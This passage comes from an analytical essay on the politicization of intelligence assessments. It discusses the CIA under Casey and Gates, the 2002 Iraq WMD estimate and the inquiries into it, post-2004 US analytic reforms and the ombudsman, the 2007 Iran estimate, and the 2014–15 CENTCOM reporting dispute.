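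Gates had ordered an internal review, which three officers finished in July 1985. They called the paper impressive, but criticised its lack of balance and said a preface like Oliver's might have prevented misunderstanding. Gates testified that he was troubled to read that some people had tried to respond to what they thought senior managers wanted. He sent the review to the offices that had worked on the paper, but said he had not sent it to the president, the vice president or the secretary of state.

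It remains uncertain whether the paper was right. Hibbits said that a 1987 estimate found no conclusive evidence of Soviet involvement, and that new evidence had since appeared on both sides. The CIA's clearer fault was giving its readers one side of a case without telling them so. Team B's report was just as one-sided, but it opened with a note that its views were the authors' own, not those of the agencies or their director.

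### Where the slant came from

Little of the testimony blamed contact with policymakers. Most of the complaints came from the Soviet office, which had recently moved to a building far from headquarters and probably had less contact than most. Its analysts worried about the preferences of their own director, Casey, and institutional separation could not protect them from him. The agency he directed was also running secret wars against Soviet-backed governments in Afghanistan and Nicaragua.

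Casey's and Gates's opinions had much of their effect through the way managers reviewed papers. Hibbits said that Gates regularly returned the Soviet office's papers with corrections of substance as well as style. Analysts and managers learned what would pass and began to censor themselves. When one analyst proposed a paper on Soviet use of chemical agents in the Third World, middle managers, by this account, rejected it without being told to, because it would find no clear evidence and would probably only upset Gates.

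Carolyn Ekedahl, another Soviet specialist, described the same caution. When her managers asked for a paper on the Soviet position in the Third World, she had them check that the head of the office really wanted one, because she expected senior managers to dislike any honest answer. She and a colleague found that Soviet activity was levelling off or declining. Managers who had arrived after a reorganisation said the paper was irrelevant and cancelled it. Gates replied that the directorate had published several assessments on the subject.

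Something similar happened with an estimate on Iran in May 1985. Graham Fuller, the National Intelligence Officer for the region, replaced the Soviet office's section with his own and cited Gates's approval when he circulated it. Fuller maintained that analysts could still object. Gates testified that Fuller had used his name without his knowledge. According to Ekedahl, the Soviet office's representative saw little point in objecting once he believed Gates had chosen Fuller's section. Jennifer Glaudemans, a former analyst who worked on the estimate, told Democracy Now! (2006) that no evidence supported its main judgment about the Soviet Union.

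Gates's defenders had substantial evidence too. In his time the CIA told the administration, unwelcome as it was, that the United States could not stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe and that Soviet procurement had stopped growing. The inspector general could not identify a concrete case of slanting, but found that many analysts, especially junior ones in the Soviet office, believed that managers were slanting their work. Self-censorship would be hard for an inspector to find, since it leaves few altered drafts. MacEachin testified that Goodman's division saw itself "in a holy war with the Administration" and dismissed competing views. If he was right, some of Gates's corrections were overdue.

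Charles Allen, a senior officer who supported Gates, pointed out that analysts of Soviet weapons rarely complained, although Casey and Gates cared just as much about weapons. Allen thought that scientists and engineers were more used to defending their conclusions. Another reason is probably that missile tests and satellite photographs could settle some of their arguments. The yes-men model predicts the most conformity on questions that no evidence will settle soon, such as Moscow's role in the shooting.

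The managers' convictions and the review process therefore seem to have done more damage than analysts' closeness to policymakers. Casey was entitled to his opinion and could hardly have hidden it. But Gates could have let a second senior officer, with no known view on Soviet policy, approve the papers on which Casey's opinion was strongest. He could also have asked for the case against Soviet involvement alongside the case for it. Neither step would have limited analysts' contact with policymakers.

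The committee backed Gates by 11 votes to 4 (Congressional Record), and the Senate confirmed him. On 16 March 1992 he told staff in the CIA auditorium that even the perception of tainted analysis "deeply troubles us" (Gates 1992, *Guarding Against Politicization*). He also still worried about false alarms, and warned that year about "unwarranted concerns about politicization" (quoted in a textbook by Pherson and Pherson).

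At the hearings he had offered eight proposals, including judging managers partly on their openness to other views, asking the inspector general to watch the analytic process, and having retired senior officers hear complaints. The proposals gave analysts more people to turn to but did not change managers' control over drafts.

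## Iraq's weapons, 2002: analysts who knew what was wanted

By the autumn of 2002, anyone who read a newspaper knew which answer President George W. Bush preferred about Iraq, just as the CIA analysts who wrote about the shooting of the Pope in 1985 had known which answer their director preferred. Bush was threatening war because, he said, Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that Vice President Dick Cheney had publicly stated the same things as fact before the agencies finished their joint estimate.

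### Three weeks in September

On 9 September, with Congress about to vote on authorising a war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes within three weeks. Estimates usually take months. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, the agencies had never written one devoted to those programmes.

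The fullest account of what followed is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. Bush appointed the commission in 2004, led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. It found that agency representatives had settled the text in one very long meeting, and that the committee of nuclear specialists that often advises on such disputes had not met to discuss this one. The drafters thought the hurry had probably not changed their conclusions.

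Some of the hurry was avoidable. In July the Senate committee's chairman had asked for an estimate that would have covered Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office did not tell the officers responsible. The National Intelligence Council was already working on an unclassified account of Iraq's weapons, having accepted a White House request for one in May. A July draft of that account appears in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008). The agencies thus started on the public case before the estimate that was supposed to support it. Phrases such as "we assess" were lost when the drafters tried to make the two papers consistent. Patricia Wald, a retired federal judge who had served on the commission, wrote in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006) that the public version left out 15 of the estimate's 40 caveats.

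The table compares the main judgments with earlier assessments and with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched the country after the March 2003 invasion. Most of the judgments appear in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

| Programme | Earlier assessments | October 2002 estimate | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No major steps towards a restart (December 2000) | Restarted; a weapon probable within the decade | No attempt to restart after 1991 |
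| Biological | Iraq could have weapons | Iraq has weapons and mobile factories | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | 10 to 100 tonnes | Production renewed; probably 100 to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpiles |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, but about little else.

### The tubes and Curveball

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them in a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. They were made of the same alloy and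 to the same dimensions as the tubes in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made very inefficient centrifuges. Producing one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges, and Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000.

CIA analysts could easily have checked the rocket explanation. In early September 2002 an officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Like Casey's reasoning about Soviet support for terrorism, this left very little that could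 count as evidence against the theory.

The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons relied mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom the agencies called Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports of his claims that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories. The foreign intelligence service that handled him did not let American officers question him until 2004. By then, CIA analysts had learned that he had lost his government job in 1995 and had been abroad at the time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed at one of the sites.

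Kent had complained that readers who do not know a report's source cannot weigh it. The officials who agreed on the estimate did not know how heavily its biological section relied on one person, or that the Pentagon's intelligence service had already declared another source a fabricator. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticised the CIA for keeping important details about its sources from analysts who needed them. But more openness might not have been enough, because the CIA's operations directorate told some analysts about warning signs in Curveball's case and they still believed him.

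### What four inquiries concluded

The Senate committee looked for pressure mainly by asking people whether they had felt any. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, publicly invited analysts to come forward, and at a closed hearing he asked many of those who wrote the estimate, with senior officials from the agencies present. One analyst said he had felt some pressure, but it concerned Cuba. No analyst told the committee that pressure had changed a judgment on Iraq's weapons.

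The committee also asked about Cheney, who had visited the CIA some five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. Analysts who briefed him on Iraq's weapons said they were asked probing questions but not pushed towards an answer. The CIA's head of analysis conceded that officials had kept returning to certain points, but she remembered them doing so about terrorism, not weapons. Richard Kerr, whom the CIA's director had asked to review the agencies' work on Iraq, said some people had complained to his team that so much questioning was a form of pressure. He considered the questioning normal, and his team would not name those who had complained.

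The committee's Republicans and Democrats agreed on most of the report but split over pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. John Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, thought his colleagues had defined pressure too narrowly (PBS (2004)). He cited the CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints of slanted analysis. The ombudsman had described a "hammering" of analysts over Iraq that was harder than anything he had seen in his career. But the ombudsman had also interviewed analysts confidentially in late 2003 and found none who had changed a judgment because of it.

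The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) reached a similar conclusion. The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but that analysts had reported what they believed. It blamed poor collection, untested assumptions and a failure to admit how thin the evidence was. It also said that policymakers should question analysts more sharply, and that doing so was not politicization. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

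In Britain the argument was about a dossier that the government published in September 2002 to win over a doubtful public and Parliament. Its authority came from the Joint Intelligence Committee, the Cabinet Office body that agrees Britain's intelligence assessments. Officials in the prime minister's office knew the evidence had gaps. One of them, Daniel Pruce, suggested issuing the dossier in the committee's name because this "makes it more interesting to the media". The political scientist Joshua Rovner quotes the exchange in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the American research institute FPRI.

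Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported on the British intelligence in July 2004. He found no deliberate distortion, but judged that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of what the intelligence could support and had omitted the warnings in the classified assessments. He thought the committee had strained its neutrality by taking responsibility for a document meant for advocacy. He recommended that its chairman be someone demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in his last post. Like Kent's remedy, this would give the adviser less reason to satisfy ministers' preferences, though he would still know them.

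Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the war found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but it did find that Tony Blair had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. It also found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. Wald makes the same criticism of the Americans, arguing that no one in Washington seriously considered that Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions but stayed vague about it so that Iran and Israel would still fear him.

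### Why the analysts' denials do not settle it

Analysts who say that nobody made them change a judgment are probably telling the truth. But once a policymaker has announced his answer on television, an analyst may move towards it without being ordered to and without noticing. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had not yet taken a position moved towards their audience's views when they knew what those views were, although nobody had asked them to. Investigators who ask about pressure would therefore hear an honest "no" whether the president's preference had a large effect or none.

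Paul Pillar, the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia in 2002, wrote in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He described a strong wind blowing steadily in one direction and thought analysts would naturally want to bend with it, even unconsciously, but he did not claim that officials had dictated judgments. The officer in his post had told the commission of a "zeitgeist" and a growing conviction among analysts that war was inevitable, but added that he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had.

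The clearest evidence for Pillar's view came from the Energy Department. Its experts rejected the centrifuge theory, but the department agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Its representative at the estimate's coordination meeting told the commission that he had felt no political pressure, direct or indirect. He also said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that the programme had restarted. He seems to have seen no conflict between these statements. The commission recorded both but found no politicization, even under the CIA's broad definition, which covers manipulating judgments to please policymakers without being told to.

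Its evidence on managers also casts some doubt on that finding. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. After the invasion, two of the centre's analysts pressed it to correct its work, one on biological and one on chemical weapons, and both had to leave. A former analyst there said managers had been slow to disown Curveball because of how it would look to the "Seventh Floor", meaning the CIA's leaders, and to "downtown", meaning the policymakers.

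But these habits extended beyond the work on Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytic directorate.

Officials' interest could also affect the evidence. When a senior reader of the President's Daily Brief asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out as another article in the Brief, so one person's curiosity could produce a series of articles that made a subject look more important to other readers. Analysts also thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002, but Wald notes that part of the increase probably came from satellites photographing the sites more often. As in the yes-men model, policymakers could mistake the results of their own attention for new information about Iraq, even if every analyst was honest.

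### Public commitment and the need for agreement

In *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview with his university, SMU, Rovner says that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy use intelligence to win over sceptics at home. People tend to overrate secret information, so an estimate that agrees with the president is valuable to him, and one that disagrees does him a lot of damage. A leader who has made no such commitment can simply ignore an unwelcome paper. On this view, the moment to watch for is when officials stop tolerating doubts and start needing agreement.

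In his FPRI essay, Rovner argues that until mid-2002 analysts were candid about how little they knew, and different agencies reached very different conclusions. Then officials began asking the same questions repeatedly, and papers written for them grew more certain while internal ones stayed ambiguous. On 1 August the CIA sent senior officials a paper that confidently linked the aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme. The National Intelligence Estimate raised the upper limit on Iraq's chemical stockpile from 100 tonnes to 500. Rovner traces the higher figure to the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not to any new report.

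Comparing the two countries also supports his argument. The CIA was separate from the departments that made Iraq policy, while the British committee sat in the Cabinet Office, close to ministers. Yet assessments hardened in both countries in the same months, as leaders prepared to argue publicly for war. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-policy relations and the problem of politicization*, compared similar pairs of cases from the Vietnam War and from the arguments over Soviet forces in the 1970s, and found that domestic politics explained them better than organisation did. The sample is small and Rovner chose the cases, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

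His theory is most useful for explaining what happened after October 2002. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn and began sending back the first new data since 1998. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their conclusions. Because they had published those conclusions, changing them would have meant admitting the mistake in public while their governments were using them to argue for war.

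### Robert Jervis's reply

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued, in a 2006 article on the official inquiries and in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, that politicization explained little of the error and that most of it came from reasonable but wrong inferences. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years. It seemed much more plausible that Iraq was still hiding something than that it had secretly disarmed and would not prove it. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have led them to the truth. He also pointed out that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, believed Iraq had banned weapons, even though their governments did not want that answer.

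The dates support him. CIA analysts adopted the centrifuge theory in 2001, before the 11 September attacks and well before the campaign for war. Curveball's reports led the agencies to begin raising their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, under President Clinton. Analysts also feared repeating the mistake they had discovered in 1991, when they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had judged.

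Jervis also argued that if pressure alone could change analysts' judgments, it should have changed them on whether Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda. Officials wanted evidence of an alliance at least as much as evidence of weapons, and the repeated questioning that the CIA's head of analysis remembered was about terrorism. Yet the analysts did not give way. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate committee that his colleagues had kept to their assessment, although they knew that Pentagon officials would have liked more conclusive links.

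The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks because they shared reports, often without naming the source, so one source could reach several capitals and look like independent confirmation. Curveball's claims reached Washington through a foreign service. On the tubes, which the services could physically examine, the British committee found no definitive evidence of a nuclear purpose, and the Australian agency repeatedly changed its assessment.

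Jervis is probably right that most analysts would have believed Iraq had some weapons even if the president had said nothing. The president's announced preference matters more for how certain they sounded. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) similarly concludes that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. An estimate that gave the same best guess but stated the analysts' doubts would have been more informative, because members of Congress would have known how little evidence supported it.

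By 2002 the analysts already knew which answer policymakers preferred, so it was too late to shield them. In the models, such leakage weakens shielding gradually, and by then it was complete. But someone could still have asked the analysts for evidence against that answer. In October 2003 the Senate committee's staff requested all the intelligence suggesting that Iraq had no active programmes, and the agencies took about a month to supply it. A similar request in 2002 would have given analysts a reason to collect evidence for the unwelcome answer.

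### The dissent from the State Department

Only the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research rejected the nuclear judgment. It wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing an integrated nuclear weapons programme. It thought the aluminium tubes were most likely for artillery rockets and called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". But it still believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain nuclear capabilities, and the Iraq Survey Group later found no such effort. The bureau did not dissent from the main judgments on chemical and biological weapons.

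This is the opposite of what Kent's reasoning would predict. The bureau worked for the secretary of state, in a department with a policy to defend, while the CIA had the separation that Kent recommended.

Expertise does not explain the dissent. The bureau had no centrifuge laboratory and explicitly relied on the Energy Department's specialists to assess the tubes, yet the specialists' own department accepted the wider conclusion. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket when it told its colleagues that the tubes were poor material for rockets.

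The bureau's main advantage was that it considered the other agencies' arguments together. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq had restarted its programme. The Energy Department said the tubes were for something else, but that magnets, machine tools and the African uranium reports were enough without them. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other evidence was not enough, the conclusion was unsupported. The phrase "most agencies" hid this because it made the two appear to agree. Unlike the CIA, the bureau had also not spent 18 months defending the centrifuge theory.

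Leadership seems to have mattered too. A former office director in the bureau told the Senate committee that the bureau felt protected from politics and that its analysts could "call it like they saw it". The assistant secretary who ran it said that if its work did not persuade Secretary of State Colin Powell, the bureau was at fault for not arguing well enough. An analyst told the committee that the bureau had a solid record of stating its views whether or not they suited policymakers. Such a reputation probably makes the next dissent easier.

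Being inside the department did not shield the bureau from policymakers. The dispute over Cuba that was reported to the Senate committee began when an analyst proposed softer wording for a speech by John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control. Bolton called him in and berated him, and six months later asked to have him taken off his subject. The analyst's superiors criticised his choice of words and told him to limit his contact with Bolton's office, but they refused to reassign him, a protection that depended on who his superiors were.

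Answering to Powell may also have helped the bureau, because in October 2002 he had staked less on the nuclear claim than Bush or Cheney had. The CIA's director answered to the president. The bureau's former head told the commission that an intelligence chief must be close to the president to matter, but that closeness threatens his objectivity. He also said that policymakers had never pressed him for the "right" answer on Iraq. That fits Rovner's theory, but one dissent cannot show whether Powell's position, the bureau's leaders or its distance from the original theory mattered most.

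The Defense Intelligence Agency, like the bureau, belonged to a policy department, the Pentagon, but it supported the centrifuge theory. Being inside a policy department therefore does not determine whether an agency is independent.

The dissent had little effect. It appeared at the end of the key judgments. Powell acknowledged the disagreement when he spoke to the United Nations in February 2003, but he said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. An analyst in the bureau said that Bolton's office ignored the bureau's views and listened to the CIA instead. After the war, reforms gave dissent more protection, but policymakers could still choose which agency to listen to.

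### The Office of Special Plans

Policymakers who disliked the agencies' answer on al-Qaeda could also produce their own. A small group under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, reread raw intelligence reports on links between Iraq and terrorists. The Office of Special Plans, in the same part of the Pentagon, prepared policy for the war. Critics often call both the Office of Special Plans. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that two Pentagon offices compiled their own intelligence on Iraq.

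The Pentagon's staff had some legitimate reasons to want another look. Davis, writing for CIA analysts in January 2003 in response to this dispute, listed the complaints of policymakers such as Paul Wolfowitz, by then deputy secretary of defense. Wolfowitz held that firm predictions on uncertain matters let one side in a policy dispute use an estimate against the other, and that alternative interpretations would serve everybody better. The estimate on Iraq's weapons later proved him right about firm predictions, though in that case the prediction favored his side.

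But the Pentagon group sent its assessments directly to White House officials without the agencies' review (Tomes, 2015, *On the Politicization of Intelligence*), rather than offering them to analysts as alternatives to test. In the summer of 2002 Feith's staff briefed George Tenet, the CIA's director, on their case for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In September they gave the White House a version that included criticism of the agencies' methods that Tenet had not seen. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that these activities were legal and authorised but inappropriate, because the staff had presented conclusions that differed from the agencies' consensus without making the disagreement clear.

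The Senate committee found little sign that the Pentagon's policy staff had changed what the agencies wrote. A former desk officer who accused the Office of Special Plans of exaggeration could not name a case in which its talking points differed from the agencies' analysis at the time. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued to doubt Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda, so on that subject they stayed independent of the policy staff.

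Officials still told the public something else. In 2008 the Senate committee concluded that Bush and Cheney had claimed close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the available intelligence did not support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. In 1961 the Bay of Pigs planners had set up their own intelligence section and got the answer they needed about an uprising. Feith's staff did much the same, but by 2002 the agencies' analysts knew about the policy and had already given their answer. They could not persuade the White House to prefer it.

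## Rules and an ombudsman: US reforms since 2004 and the Central Command dispute

After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress and the agencies wrote rules meant to make slanted reports easier to spot and gave analysts an official to complain to. They did not withhold more information from analysts.

### The 2004 Act and Directive 203

In December 2004 Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. Section 1017 makes the director responsible for ensuring that the agencies consider alternative explanations. Section 1019 requires the director to put someone in charge of keeping finished reports "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) quotes it. Section 1020 provides for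 an official whom analysts can approach about biased or politicized work.

The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The first version dates from June 2007, and James Clapper, then the director, signed the present text on 2 January 2015. ODNI has since made two technical amendments, one in 2022 to strengthen the ombudsman's position and a later one to require yearly training. The directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in April 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* showed no replacement that July.

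The directive bars analysts from shaping a judgment to suit an audience or a policy, and from being swayed by "the force of preference for a particular policy". That wording covers an analyst's own preferences as well as a president's. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, examine plausible alternatives, and tell readers when a judgment has changed or agencies significantly disagree. Had these rules applied in 2002, readers of that year's estimate on Iraq should have learned how much of it rested on Curveball, and that agencies agreed about a nuclear programme for different reasons.

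The directive also assigns numerical ranges to terms of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "unlikely" 20 to 45. Such definitions would have settled the argument among Sherman Kent's colleagues over "serious possibility". Confidence describes the strength of the evidence, not the odds of the event, so an analyst with excellent sources may have high confidence that a coup has only an even chance. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

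These reforms do not keep analysts from knowing what policymakers want. The directive tells analysts to stay aware of "customer activities and schedules," from which they can usually tell what an official hopes to hear, and to explain what their findings imply for American interests, much as Kent had advised in 1949.

The rules also apply to finished reports, so a reviewer can check whether a report states its uncertainties but has nothing to review when a report was never written. The directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, but this is its hardest standard to enforce.

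### The ombudsman

ODNI's ombudsman advises the director on objectivity, counsels analysts, arbitrates disputes and can open an inquiry. Since 2022 the ombudsman has reported to a deputy director but worked independently, and may not hold any other post in the office. Analysts at other agencies must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they think doing so would expose them. Conversations with the ombudsman are confidential unless they reveal serious misconduct or a breach of the law. The directive does not let the ombudsman change a report or punish anyone.

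A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, gives the CIA its own ombudsman, who investigates complaints, decides in writing whether politicization occurred and recommends a remedy. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the ombudsman must also monitor subjects where the risk of slanting is high, in case the CIA's position on them changes for the wrong reasons. But the CIA's director appoints the ombudsman. Under this arrangement, analysts who thought Director William Casey was pressuring them in 1985 would have had to complain to someone he had appointed.

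The U.S. Code now also requires a yearly survey of analysts about objectivity. Another provision requires each agency's mandatory training on Directive 203 to cover how to report politicization.

### The Iran estimate of 2007

A few months after the new rules were introduced, the intelligence agencies publicly contradicted President Bush. In October 2007 he suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran could lead to a third world war. On 3 December the government published the main judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. Two years earlier they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

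The drafters did much of what the directive asks. They included a page explaining their terms and a table comparing the 2005 judgments with the new ones. They also recorded that the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme.

But the estimate still misled hurried readers. The drafters explained in a footnote that "nuclear weapons programme" meant weapon design and secret work on uranium. Iran's declared uranium enrichment continued, and making the nuclear material is generally harder than designing the weapon. Someone who read only the opening sentence could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

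Analysts had clearly been able to defy a well-known policy preference. It is harder to say whether they overcorrected. John Bolton, who had left the government by then, complained that former State Department officials with a softer view of Iran had shaped the estimate. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard not to repeat the Iraq mistake that they underestimated Iran. The main judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons work had taken place before the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009.

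The estimate is weak evidence that the rules worked, because new intelligence and the memory of Iraq would probably have made analysts more candid anyway.

### Central Command, 2014 and 2015

Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. In June 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and in August the command began air strikes against the group while helping to train the Iraqi army. Military intelligence staffs normally report on the enemy and leave assessments of friendly forces to the operations staff. With few American troops in Iraq, the command's analysts also had to assess the Iraqi army, so they were in effect judging their own command's work. Westmoreland's intelligence officers were in much the same position in 1967.

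Most of the analysts were Defense Intelligence Agency employees but worked under the command's officers. A new intelligence chief, Major General Steven Grove, and a new deputy, Gregory Ryckman, arrived within weeks of each other around the fall of Mosul. They edited reports more heavily than their predecessors. They cut the daily intelligence summary from more than ten pages to two or three, and stopped analysts from clearing other agencies' drafts without approval.

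In May 2015 an analyst complained to the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general that the leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. A second analyst made similar allegations.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) gives examples of edits in which "flee" became "leave" and "slow progress" became "deliberate progress". In one draft, Iraqi forces had lost control of a city. In the final version, they had "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods". Some witnesses defended such changes as a preference for military terms over emotional ones.

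The leaders' standard of proof probably mattered more than their choice of words. Grove was wary of reports that American officers working with the Iraqis had not confirmed. On one draft, Ryckman wrote that analysts should "NEVER" comment on that kind of Iraqi action without confirmation, which he later changed to "VERY SELDOM". Suppose Iraqi units advance ten times and retreat ten times in a month, and the officers confirm eight advances but only four retreats. A summary limited to confirmed events will show twice as many advances as retreats, even though everything in it is true.

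### Two inquiries, two conclusions

The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016), made up of three Republican congressmen, reported in August 2016 that Central Command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq had been consistently more positive than those of other agencies and typically more optimistic than events warranted. Weekly and monthly reports for the command's senior leaders were also generally more optimistic than similar reports that its commander, General Lloyd Austin, was unlikely to see, a gap that had also appeared in 2002 over Iraq.

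The command's public claims went further. In the first half of 2015 Austin told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch". The group took Ramadi in May. Austin's intelligence leaders told the task force that the phrase had not reflected their best assessment.

The task force relied heavily on a survey that ODNI ran between August and October 2015. The respondents were 125 of the command's analysts and managers. More than half said the command's procedures and structure hampered objective analysis. Forty per cent said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year. Of the 71 who added comments, 32 alleged distortion to fit a positive story, and four said someone had delayed or altered reports to avoid contradicting officials' testimony to Congress. The results were significantly worse than those of other agencies and commands.

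In January 2017 the Defense Department's Inspector General, who had many more staff and far better access, concluded that Central Command's intelligence leaders had not falsified intelligence or systematically or intentionally distorted it.

| | House task force, August 2016 | Inspector General, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 10, plus a call with the first complainant | 120 |
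| Documents | A limited set of finished reports | More than 17 million files searched |
| Main comparison | The command's reports against other agencies' reports and later events | First drafts against final versions |
| Analysts reporting distortion or suppression, from the 2015 survey | 40 per cent | 38 per cent (45 of 119) |
| Conclusion | Reports too optimistic | No systematic or intentional distortion |

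The Inspector General's team drew a random sample of 140 reports from 1,301 and traced 137 of them from first draft to final version. They found 223 substantive changes, 60 of which affected the tone. Of these, 45 concerned Islamic State, with 30 making the group look weaker and 15 making it look stronger. The other 15 changes in tone concerned Iraqi forces and split almost evenly. The team also judged each report's overall tone and found that editing had changed it on Islamic State in 14 reports. In nine of those the group looked stronger after editing, which counts against the complaint.

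The team did not find the split of 30 to 15 statistically significant. If every edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But edits to the same report are not independent, so a more cautious test is reasonable. The figures don't settle whether the editing was neutral. For 31 of the 32 reports concerned, the team could not find out why an edit had affected the tone.

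The larger weakness of comparing drafts with final versions is that it cannot detect self-censorship. If analysts soften their first drafts under pressure, their managers' edits will look harmless. The Inspector General concluded that some analysts did censor themselves and did not submit assessments they thought would conflict with their leaders' narrative. One manager told the investigators there were "only so many times" a three-star general could berate you before you reconsidered your wording.

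This argument lets critics treat clean drafts as proof of pressure, so comparing the command's reports with those of other agencies matters. On this point, the Inspector General's evidence partly matched the task force's. Some officials at other agencies found the command's reports consistent with their own, while others found them more positive, though not unreasonable. None of these officials had compared the reports systematically.

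The two conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The task force mainly asked whether the reports were too optimistic and concluded that they were, while the Inspector General mainly asked whether anyone had deliberately made them so and concluded that no one had. If managers honestly demanded more proof for bad news, and analysts learned to expect this, the reports would have been too optimistic without anyone intending it.

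Politics may also have played a part, since the task force was made up of Republicans examining a war under a Democratic president, and the Inspector General worked inside the Pentagon. But *Intelligence Questions*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out that the task force did not say the White House or the commanders had asked for the changes. Adam Schiff, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the command's process had been too insular and had left too little room for dissent. The Inspector General made 28 recommendations to improve management and one asking senior officials to review the leaders' performance.

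Directive 203 applied to the command throughout and had already been the agencies' standard for seven years. The Inspector General thought better use of the directive's rule on alternatives could have eased the conflict. One of the 28 recommendations was for the Defense Intelligence Agency to explain to new analysts what its ombudsman does, which suggests many did not know. The survey brought the problem to light, but according to the task force, several of the command's intelligence leaders disputed the results, and neither the command nor the agencies above it took any demonstrable step to fix it.

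### Whether independence made analysts more accurate

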